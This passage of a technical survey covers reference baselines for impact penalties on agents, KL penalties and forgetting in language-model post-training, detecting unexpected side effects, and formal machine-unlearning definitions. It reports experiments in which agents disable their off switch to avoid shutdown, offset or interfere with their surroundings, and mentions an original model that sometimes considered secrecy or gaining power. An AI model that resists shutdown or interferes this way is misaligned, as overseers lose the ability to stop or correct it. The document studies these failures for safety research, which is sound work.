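In the vase world, the agent offset as predicted under the inaction baseline, but only with some measures. Undiscounted unreachability gives no penalty while the vase is safe, because the agent could still put it back on the belt and reach the baseline state, so there is nothing to offset. Discounting adds a penalty for the steps this would take, so the agent offsets and its score falls to 0. Penalizing all changes, rather than only losses, has the same effect, because an agent with an intact vase can reach states that are out of reach in the baseline, where the vase is broken. The losses-only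 version of attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to learning that had not converged.

In the box world, unreachability scored 0 under all three baselines, for the reason given earlier, while the other two measures scored close to 1.

Across these three worlds, relative reachability and attainable utility did best with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability did equally well with the inaction baseline when it penalized only losses. However, this combination does not deter the agent from disabling the switch in the off-switch world, where the episode otherwise ends before the agent can reach its goal. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has been shut down and can reach nothing, so disabling the switch causes no loss by comparison and the penalty is zero. Penalizing all changes does deter the agent, but it also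 discourages changes that people would welcome.

All the starting-state penalties kept the agent from touching the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The starting-state baseline, which failed in the sushi world, did better here than the inaction baseline. This result depends on how the designer models a shutdown, since it does not hold in a similar world where interruption freezes the agent and the episode continues. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline with the off switch, because their rollout code assumed a deterministic world.

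### Attainable utility preservation

The missing comparison comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who designed the off-switch world. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The value Qᵢ(s, a) is what the agent could achieve on goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the agent receives

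R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator keeps the penalty independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues generated 30 auxiliary goals at random, so none of them described the side effects to avoid. Five such goals were enough in the box world.

They then changed one design choice at a time and tested each version in five worlds. Three of these resemble the box, off-switch and vase worlds. In the fourth, a person paces across the agent's path and the agent should not bump into them. The fifth tests whether the agent interferes: a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should let it arrive.

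| Version | Box | Person in path | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline, all changes) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a simulator | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
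| Relative reachability (inaction, losses only) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The stepwise baseline passes the off-switch test only when the agent can look ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the penalty were measured against an actual shutdown, it would be 250. The agents that passed used a perfect model to compare futures up to step 9, by which time the inactive agent has been shut down.

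With attainable utility, the starting-state baseline protected the off switch in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments but not in Turner and colleagues'. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 by default, and their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. But with λ that high, none of their AUP agents would finish a task by reaching a goal square. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and makes the penalty λ, so the total, 1 − λ, is negative. Failing to reach the goal is the right outcome in the off-switch world, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each world, so they could have picked a value there that would be useless elsewhere.

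### What a small world with a perfect simulator can show

Grid-world experiments provide good evidence that an incentive exists. If changing only the baseline makes the agent take the sushi, the baseline caused the behaviour, and the agent found the loophole through ordinary learning. In a larger environment, the same behaviour could come from poor training or a bad estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

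These experiments are much weaker evidence that a combination is safe, because the designers built each world around a failure they already had in mind. None of the worlds contains a side effect the agent ought to undo, such as the open front door, so the main weakness of the stepwise baseline could not show up. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, went back to the inaction baseline because of that weakness, even though the stepwise baseline had done better in the earlier experiments.

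Their new method rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. In a deterministic world, the credit for each task is the smaller of what the agent could achieve from its current state and what it could achieve from the baseline state. The agent therefore earns nothing for saving sushi that the customer would have eaten anyway. By their formal definition, a penalty or bonus creates an interference incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when there is no task reward. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds. In grid-world tests, only the agents trained without the baseline interfered.

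The size of the world also limits exact relative reachability, which compares every pair of states. A world of 50 states has 2,500 pairs, and a world of a billion states has 10¹⁸. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) write that the earlier grid worlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife, a more demanding test, has billions.

### SafeLife and random surroundings

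*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, adding or removing cells to complete patterns or clear unwanted ones. Fragile green patterns lie in its way, and it gets no reward for sparing them. Some levels also have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

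In levels with spawners, doing nothing can lead to many different outcomes, so Wainwright and Eckersley use a distribution of states as the baseline. They run the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then sample 1,000 further states and calculate how often each square holds each type of cell. They do the same after the agent's run. The side-effect score is the earth-mover distance between the two distributions, which is roughly the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Yellow cells get a score of about 0.1 by chance, even if the agent never touches them.

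This baseline needs a full simulation, so they used it only for scoring. In training, some agents received a simpler penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives average results for the task of removing cells, on scales with a maximum of 1.

| Level | λ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
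| No spawners | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without spawners, the starting-state penalty reduced the damage and lowered performance only slightly. With spawners and λ = 0.5, disturbance of the yellow cells rose from chance level to 0.91. The starting state contained few yellow cells, so the agent destroyed new ones as they appeared. This is the sushi result on a larger scale. Whether clearing the yellow cells counts as damage depends on the baseline, because it brings the level closer to its starting state but takes it far from what would have happened without the agent. At λ = 1.5, the side effects almost disappeared, but the agent also did almost none of its task.

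In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife without a simulator. A neural network estimated how each action, compared with the no-op, would change the agent's ability to achieve a single auxiliary goal, which another network had derived from random exploration. They compared this agent with one that had no penalty and one that had a starting-state penalty. Their side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the level had evolved by itself.

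In levels with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of the agent with no penalty. The starting-state agent wandered and usually earned nothing. But in a static level where the task was to remove cells, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects, while the starting-state agent prevented far more but earned less reward. The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same in a static level, so the starting-state agent was trained with a penalty very close to the side-effect score.

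These results show that a no-op baseline can work in a large, random world without a perfect model. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the baseline alone, because the AUP and starting-state agents also used different deviation measures. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and the results varied with the set of levels.

### Later uses of a do-nothing baseline

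*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts AUP to a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and can smash any vats next to it. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline and counts only losses. The experiments measured the share of vats left intact and the share of trapped people rescued.

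In a world with an empty vat on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of intact vats from 4% to over 99%. When there was a person in the vat, an agent with no penalty rescued them 98.7% of the time, but only because it was taking the shortcut. With the penalty, rescues fell to 0.3%. The person also stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so leaving them there incurs no penalty. Tong and colleagues kept the same baseline and raised rescues to 99.8% by adding a reward for improving the other person's prospects compared with the no-op.

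Some recent work uses no baseline. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the box world, where the shortcut has a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the detour scores 43 on both. The designers needed no reference state because they wrote the penalty for pushing the box into the corner directly into the hidden score, but this works only for side effects that someone has thought of.

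*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) doubts that impact measures can help regulate advanced agents, because the measures require observable states and these agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses partial observation theoretically, with a version of AUP that uses the agent's beliefs about the state. It ranks low impact above the task reward and below obedience to humans, and supports this design with theorems.

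*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the no-op with a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy. It subtracts β times a harm rate measured against that action. One of its examples is surgery for early-stage patients, where the natural comparison is a less invasive treatment.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Several weaker models score each action the agent might take, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a baseline action. For an agent that repairs software, the baseline is the patch it produces with the least effort. In text-based games, which lack a no-op, the baseline is the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The weight of the penalty rises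 after a violation and falls otherwise, so that the violation rate approaches a chosen target. With a target of 10%, the measured rates were 9.7% for the patches and 10.9% in one of the games.

Always choosing the baseline patch fixed 12% of the software problems, compared with 29% for the unconstrained agent and 15.3% for the agent held to the 10% target. The guarantee assumes that the baseline action is never harmful, which was true of the baseline patches because the experimenters arranged it. Overman and Bayati also tried four different baseline actions and found violation rates within 1.1 percentage points of the target each time. This is expected with any baseline, because the weight adjusts until the rate matches the target. The result doesn't show how much useful work the agent would do under each baseline.

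## Measuring change from the original model during further training

Developers often train a finished language model further, for example to improve its mathematics or legal work, and want the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. This is another side-effects problem, but here the aim is to protect the model itself rather than its surroundings. The usual baseline is the original model, meaning the model before the further training.

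### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a prompt x, writes a response y and earns a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model acts as a policy π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Rewards alone put no limit on how far training changes the model, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref. Training then maximises

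J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

The averages are taken over the training prompts and, for the reward, also over the model's own responses. The formula has the same structure as the one for the agent and the vase, with the reference policy as the baseline.

The KL penalty is larger for new responses than for lost ones, because it averages log(π/π_ref) over the current model's responses. If a model drops a response that the reference gives 10% of the time and keeps everything else in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.11. Raising a response from 0.1% to 10%, again with everything else in proportion, gives 0.37.

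*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy that maximises this objective when the original model is the reference. Each response's probability under the original model is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of a correct answer therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/β).

### Fixed and moving references

Suppose the original model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and β = 1. The odds of a correct answer are 1 to 99, and the best policy multiplies them by e, or about 2.72. This raises the chance of a correct answer to 2.7%, and longer training doesn't raise it further. A model that was right 99.6% of the time would earn almost one more point of reward but incur a penalty of 4.56.

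The developer can get past this by resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round of training. Each round then multiplies the odds by e again. The table assumes that every round finds its best policy exactly.

| After round | Chance of a correct answer | KL from the previous round's model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
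| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 80.3% | 0.09 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 0.02 | 4.32 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

In each of the ten rounds, the model's KL divergence from that round's reference is at most 0.12, and the ten divergences sum to 0.49. Yet the final model's divergence from the original is 4.56, more than nine times that sum. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike distance, can be larger overall than the sum of its steps. Here the drift is welcome, but the numbers would be the same if the answer counted as correct were a bogus proof that an automatic checker had wrongly accepted.

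A fixed reference with β = 0.1 would lead to the same final model, since it multiplies the odds by e¹⁰ all at once. In this idealised case, resetting the reference amounts to weakening the penalty in stages. Any reason to prefer resets must therefore come from how training reaches that model.

### Coverage and reference resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer such a reason. Their central quantity is response coverage:

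C_π = E[1 / π(Y*ₓ | x)]

Here Y*ₓ is the set of responses to prompt x that earn the highest reward, and the average is over prompts. For a single prompt, coverage is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best response, so a lower number is better. A model that succeeds one time in 4 on one prompt and one time in 100 on another has a coverage of 52. Coverage matters because the model learns from its own responses, so training cannot reinforce the best ones if they almost never appear.

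Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, where the original model gives a best response at least one time in six. Twenty samples from that model would include one at least 97% of the time. They then train the model with REINFORCE, a basic method that more elaborate ones build on. The average reward rises steadily, but best responses become rarer because probability moves to responses that are good but not the best. Before the model gets within ε of the maximum reward, its coverage number and the training time both grow exponentially in 1/√ε. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause, and it happens with or without a penalty for moving away from the original model.

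For the model to get within ε of the maximum, β must be about ε or less, and a penalty that weak does little to protect rare responses. By the arithmetic above, dropping a response that the reference gave one time in six produces a KL divergence of 0.18, so the penalty subtracts 0.0018 points of reward when β is 0.01. Huang and colleagues find that the penalty has a substantial effect only after coverage has collapsed. A strong penalty would protect coverage but keep the model near its starting point, like the one stuck at 2.7%.

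Resets allow a strong penalty in every round while the model still improves over many rounds. Huang and colleagues prove this for T rounds, provided that each new policy has a KL divergence of at most 1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT)) from its round's ideal policy, where C is the original model's coverage. The final policy's average reward then falls short of the maximum by at most β · log(2C)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the original model did.

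With C = 6, β = 1 and 50 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.05, and "most prompts" means at least 77% of them. But the permitted error in each round is only about 0.0000002. Huang and colleagues show that simplified versions of common training methods can meet their condition in a reasonable number of steps, but they assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on fixed features and that the reward is linear in those features. They also treat each response as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens.

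Several developers, including those of the DeepSeek and Kimi models, already reset their references. The theory supports this practice but doesn't fully apply to it, because real training often takes only one to four gradient steps per round and sometimes omits the penalty. The guarantee also applies only to the highest-reward responses, so a model could keep excellent coverage on mathematics problems while its French got worse.

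### How far the likeness to agent baselines goes

A fixed reference resembles the starting-state baseline, and a reference that moves with the model resembles the stepwise inaction baseline. The starting-state baseline can give an agent an incentive to interfere, but a fixed reference gives no such incentive when training a model. A model's weights don't change unless someone trains it, so its starting state is also its inaction baseline.

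A reference that is updated during training still has the weakness of the stepwise baseline. Once a bad habit has entered the reference, the model is penalized for losing the habit but not for keeping it. A fixed reference keeps pulling the model back towards its old behaviour, which is a form of offsetting. That helps if the change was a bad habit and hurts if it was a new skill.

The similarity is also limited because the KL penalty measures changes in the model's outputs, not in the state of the world. Suppose a model that begins half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly" switches to "Sure" every time. This change is unimportant, but its KL divergence is 0.69. If an agent's chance of issuing a command that deletes a user's files rises from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is 0.014, about a fiftieth as large. The penalty is also computed only on the training prompts, so behaviour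 on other prompts can change without increasing it.

### Scoring forgetting against earlier performance

Tests of older skills measure more directly what a model has lost in further training. But when a model learns tasks one after another, there are several possible baselines.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as a model's best earlier accuracy on a task minus its current accuracy. In their example, a model scores 0.7 on task 1 right after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as it learns three more tasks. Forgetting is 0.3 by their definition, but 0.2 when measured from the score right after learning task 1. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also measures the drop from that score but divides by it, which gives (0.7 − 0.5)/0.7, or 0.29. If the model had scored 0.4 before any of this training, its final score would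 be a gain of 0.1 over the original model.

Another possible baseline is a model trained jointly on all the tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues use one to measure what they call intransigence, the failure to learn a new task properly. They subtract the model's accuracy on its newest task from the jointly trained model's accuracy on the same task.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, report enough scores to compare these baselines. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on seven collections of questions about images, one after another. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce supplied answers, and another with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They also trained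 a joint model on all seven collections together, using supervised fine-tuning. They did not train on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original | Joint, supervised | Sequential, supervised | Sequential, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| VizWiz | 45.5 | 64.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| Geometry3K | 37.7 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 38.4 |
| Average of seven tasks | 49.5 | 62.9 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
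| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 33.2 | 30.6 | 48.3 |

On VizWiz, which contains questions from blind people about their photographs, sequential supervised training looks harmless when compared with the original model, because the score rises by 1.3 points. But the sequentially trained model scores 17.7 points below the joint model. On Geometry3K, the pattern is reversed, and the sequentially trained model scores 17.5 points below the original model but 2.1 points above the joint model.

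Comparing the sequential model with the original measures the total effect of the training, and comparing it with the joint model isolates the effect of taking the tasks one at a time. The sequential model lost 16.9 points on MMLU-Pro but scored only 2.6 points below the joint model, so most of the loss comes from this kind of supervised training and would have occurred with the tasks in any order. Lai and colleagues call the joint model's average an upper bound, but that label doesn't fit Geometry3K, where the joint model does worse than the original.

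Using a task's best earlier score as the baseline can also mislead, because a method that learns less on a task has less to forget. By this measure, sequential supervised training lost an average of 10.4 points per task, compared with 2.3 for GRPO and 3.8 for ReMax, another reinforcement-learning method. ReMax and supervised training still finished with almost the same average accuracy, 53.9 and 54.0, because ReMax had learned less on some tasks. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, ReMax reached 33.3, compared with 62.2 for supervised training.

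### Does staying close to the original prevent forgetting?

GRPO's good results do not seem to come mainly from its KL penalty. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, average accuracy on the seven tasks fell only from 60.0 to 59.5, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. The effect on general abilities was less clear. On a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in the picture, the score fell from 88.5 to 74.2 when prompts asked for reasoning, but rose from 84.0 to 87.6 when they asked for a direct answer.

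Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on text models of up to 8 billion parameters. They set β to 0.05 or 0, then measured the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, both relative to the original model. The two settings gave similar results except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. The researchers think forgetting was low because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own current responses, which it is already likely to produce.

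A model's distance from the original can still predict how much it forgets when training doesn't penalize that distance. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, with dozens of settings and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new skill. Across both methods, forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, and a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

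Shenfeld and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a small image classifier. They trained it on clothing and on telling odd digits from even ones, then continued with the digits alone. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, while the total size of the weight changes explained only 34%. This divergence puts the original model first and the trained model second, so it is large when the trained model gives little probability to responses the original favored. The penalty uses the opposite order, which explained 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the least divergence from the original. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that what the model learns to output matters more than the choice of training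 method, at least in a small network.

Later results show that reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. In *Taming the Implicit* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on a sequence of tasks forgot little through most of the early stages but much more in later ones. According to the paper, GRPO's advantage can weaken when tasks differ strongly. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026), Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup trained three models on mathematics and tested them on science, general knowledge, safety and common misconceptions. During GRPO training, two of the three fell below their original versions in the chance that at least one of several responses was correct.

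### What an average score can hide

The deviation measure can hide a loss even when the original model is the agreed baseline. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count answers that changed from correct to wrong after training separately from those that changed from wrong to correct.

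On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes happen because the model guessed correctly either before or after training, but not both times. For questions with k options and accuracies a before training and b after it, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that change this way in each direction as (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1) and subtract it. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the answers went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Subtracting 2% from each gives 13% forgetting and 3% improvement, whereas average accuracy shows only a ten-point drop.

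Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in almost 30 combinations of models and training methods by comparing each trained model with the checkpoint it started from. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved. They caution that a newly wrong answer may mean the knowledge has become harder to draw out, not that it is gone.

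Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, extend the comparison beyond right and wrong answers. They trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and measured relative changes in knowledge, default style, tool use and other abilities. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter model had gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual robustness had fallen by 16.4%. An evaluator using only the first two tests would have missed this loss.

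### Searching for unexpected changes

All these tests require someone to know which abilities to check. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) search for differences between a model before and after an intervention, without a list of what to look for.

The method sorts prompts into groups by topic and collects both models' responses to each prompt. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then uses this description to score how well new responses fit one model or the other. These responses have no labels showing which model wrote them. A description counts as validated if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after a correction for testing many descriptions.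 The strength of the separation is the probability that the scores rank a random pair of responses, one from each model, in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5.

Pope and colleagues first checked the method on differences they created by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts on an unrelated topic led to a description that identified the persona, and on average 65% of the unrelated groups did. They then applied the method to three real interventions, using three sets of prompts on personality and values, common misconceptions, and completions of text about people and groups. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions over three runs.

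| Intervention | Personality and values (135 proposed) | Text completions (50 proposed) | Misconceptions (15 proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

Reasoning distillation trains a model on the worked reasoning of a stronger one. In this case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step and kept to the question. It also rejected harmful requests more consistently, placed more weight on honesty and favoured human supervision, whereas the original sometimes considered secrecy or gaining power. Pope and colleagues suggest that these tendencies came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained on human feedback. Confirming this would require a baseline other than the original model,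 such as a model trained on the same teacher's responses without the reasoning.

Knowledge editing changed ten facts in a model's weights, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional test with yes-or-no answers found almost no change in the model's attitudes, but its longer responses drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union.

The unlearning case compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It found no validated change in personality or values. But when completing text about people and groups, the unlearned model left blanks or placeholders, made false statements and gave vague answers more often than the original. The effect was mild, with an average separation of 0.59 and a maximum of 0.64. Finding no change is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method can only detect differences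 that the chosen prompts bring out, and it may miss rare failures.

The original model is a suitable baseline for finding these side effects, but comparing against it doesn't show which ones would occur with every method of forgetting Harry Potter. A model trained without the books might also know less about British actors. But there is no obvious reason it would leave blanks in sentences about other people, so the blanks probably come from the unlearning method. Confirming this would require comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the books.

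## Formal definitions that make retraining the baseline

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one requires a rule for deciding whether they match. Researchers have defined such rules mathematically so they can prove that a method satisfies them. Most of these definitions use the same baseline, retraining without the forget set, but measure deviation from it differently.

### Equal distributions

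*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning". *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) summarises Cao and Yang's definition as a requirement that a system give identical outputs whether someone deleted a record or never added it.

An average meets this standard easily. The numbers 1, 0, 1 and 0 average 0.5. To delete a 1, the developer subtracts its contribution of 0.25 and multiplies the result by 4/3, which gives 1/3. This is exactly the average of the remaining numbers, and the developer got it without looking at them again.

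Neural networks are harder because their weights start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) extended the definition to this case. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, saying that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data.

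Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(D, A(D), F) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ T]

For example, T could be all the models that predict diabetes for a particular patient. The left side is the chance of getting such a model by training on all the data and then unlearning F. The right side is the chance of getting one by retraining on the retain set.

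The definition compares distributions because a single model's weights can't show whether it was trained on particular data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that two models trained on the same data may have different weights, and that two models trained on different data may have the same weights.

An unlearned model can reveal the deleted record even if retraining could have produced that same model. Suppose retraining gives model X half the time and model Y the other half. An unlearning method could return X whenever the deleted record was a "yes" and Y whenever it was a "no". Exact unlearning rules this out because the method must return X half the time whatever the record was. Sekhari and colleagues describe the standard in Bourtoule and colleagues as weaker, requiring only that the output could have arisen from retraining. Bourtoule and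 colleagues do say "plausibly" in their informal description, but their formal definition requires identical distributions.

The baseline also depends on the learning algorithm A, which the developer chooses. Ginart and colleagues note that even an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset can support deletion, by publishing it again without the deleted record. Meeting the definition therefore does not guarantee any privacy for the people whose records remain.

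### Allowing a small difference

Exact equality is hard to achieve without a lot of retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a tolerance instead. Their definition requires that for every set T,

Pr[U(D, A(D), F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ T] + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance for cases where that limit fails. Without δ, an event that never happens after retraining could never happen after unlearning either.

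Suppose 20% of retrained models predict diabetes for the deleted patient, and the developer promises ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, at most 0.20 × 1.105 + 0.01, or 23.1%, of unlearned models may make that prediction. The swapped condition requires at least (0.20 − 0.01)/1.105, or 17.2%. If 30% of unlearned models predict diabetes for this patient, the method breaks the developer's promise.

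| ε | δ | Allowed if the event has a 20% chance after retraining | Allowed if it never happens after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Exactly 20% | Never |
| 0.1 | 0 | 18.1% to 22.1% | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 17.2% to 23.1% | Up to 1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 7.0% to 55.4% | Up to 1% |

With ε = 1, the guarantee allows an outcome's probability to be anywhere from about a third of its baseline value to nearly three times that value. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) warn that companies may advertise such guarantees without mentioning that the parameters are too large for the guarantees to mean much.

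Yoon and colleagues give a more general definition that allows any distance between distributions, over weights or over behaviour, as long as the baseline is retraining on the retain set. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) also loosens the requirement, by adding a number φ to the definition. The guarantee must hold only for a collection of datasets with a total probability of at least 1 − φ, instead of for every possible dataset.

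Some measures that look reasonable, such as distance from the retrained weights, can miss remaining traces of a record. Guo and colleagues give an example in which every training record has a feature of its own, and the model gives that feature a non-zero weight only if the record was in the data. Retraining without the record leaves the weight at exactly 0. A method that shrinks it to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained weights, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the record was in the data. Under the ε and δ definition, this method fails for every δ below 1, because the event "this weight is not zero" has probability 1 after unlearning and 0 after retraining.

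Their own method works on simple linear models. It uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate how the weights would change without the record, then updates them in a single step. The result is usually slightly off, so the developer also adds a random term to the loss during training, large enough to hide the error. The bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so the same noise can hide only a limited number of them.

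For least-squares regression, Guo and colleagues' step changes the weights directly and lands exactly on the retrained weights, and no noise is needed. This case doesn't fit a common classification of unlearning methods. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls methods exact if they speed up retraining and approximate if they change the weights directly.

### Retraining, or the same algorithm on clean data

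The tolerance comes from differential privacy. Training is differentially private if changing any one record changes the distribution over models by no more than a bound set by ε and δ. Guo and colleagues observe that a developer who trains this way can satisfy their definition without acting on a deletion request, because the original model is already close enough to a retrained one. Bourtoule and colleagues don't count this as unlearning because the record keeps a small influence on the model. Removing that influence completely would require ε = 0, and the model could then learn nothing from its data. Both papers use retraining as the baseline, but they disagree about whether any tolerance is acceptable.

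When unlearning methods that rely on noise are compared with plain retraining, the developer has to add noise during training too. Otherwise, the noise would distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. Adding it during training makes the model less accurate, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

Sekhari and colleagues avoid this by running the unlearning algorithm on the baseline too. One run starts from the model trained on everything and receives a request to delete F. The other, the baseline, starts from a model trained without F and receives an empty request. The two outputs must match within ε and δ. Only the unlearning algorithm needs to add noise, because it produces both outputs.

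This baseline is easier to satisfy without unlearning well. An algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same untrained model passes, because its outputs are identical in both runs. It would fail the definitions of Ginart and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, because retraining produces a different model. Sekhari and colleagues therefore measure usefulness separately. Their "deletion capacity" is the number of records an algorithm can delete while keeping its expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

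For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, their algorithm can delete roughly n/d^(1/4) of n records from a model with d weights, while a method that relies on differential privacy alone can delete roughly n/d^(1/2). For a model with 10,000 weights, their algorithm can therefore delete ten times as many records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also works without the original training data, so it cannot fall back on retraining.

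### Training on separate shards

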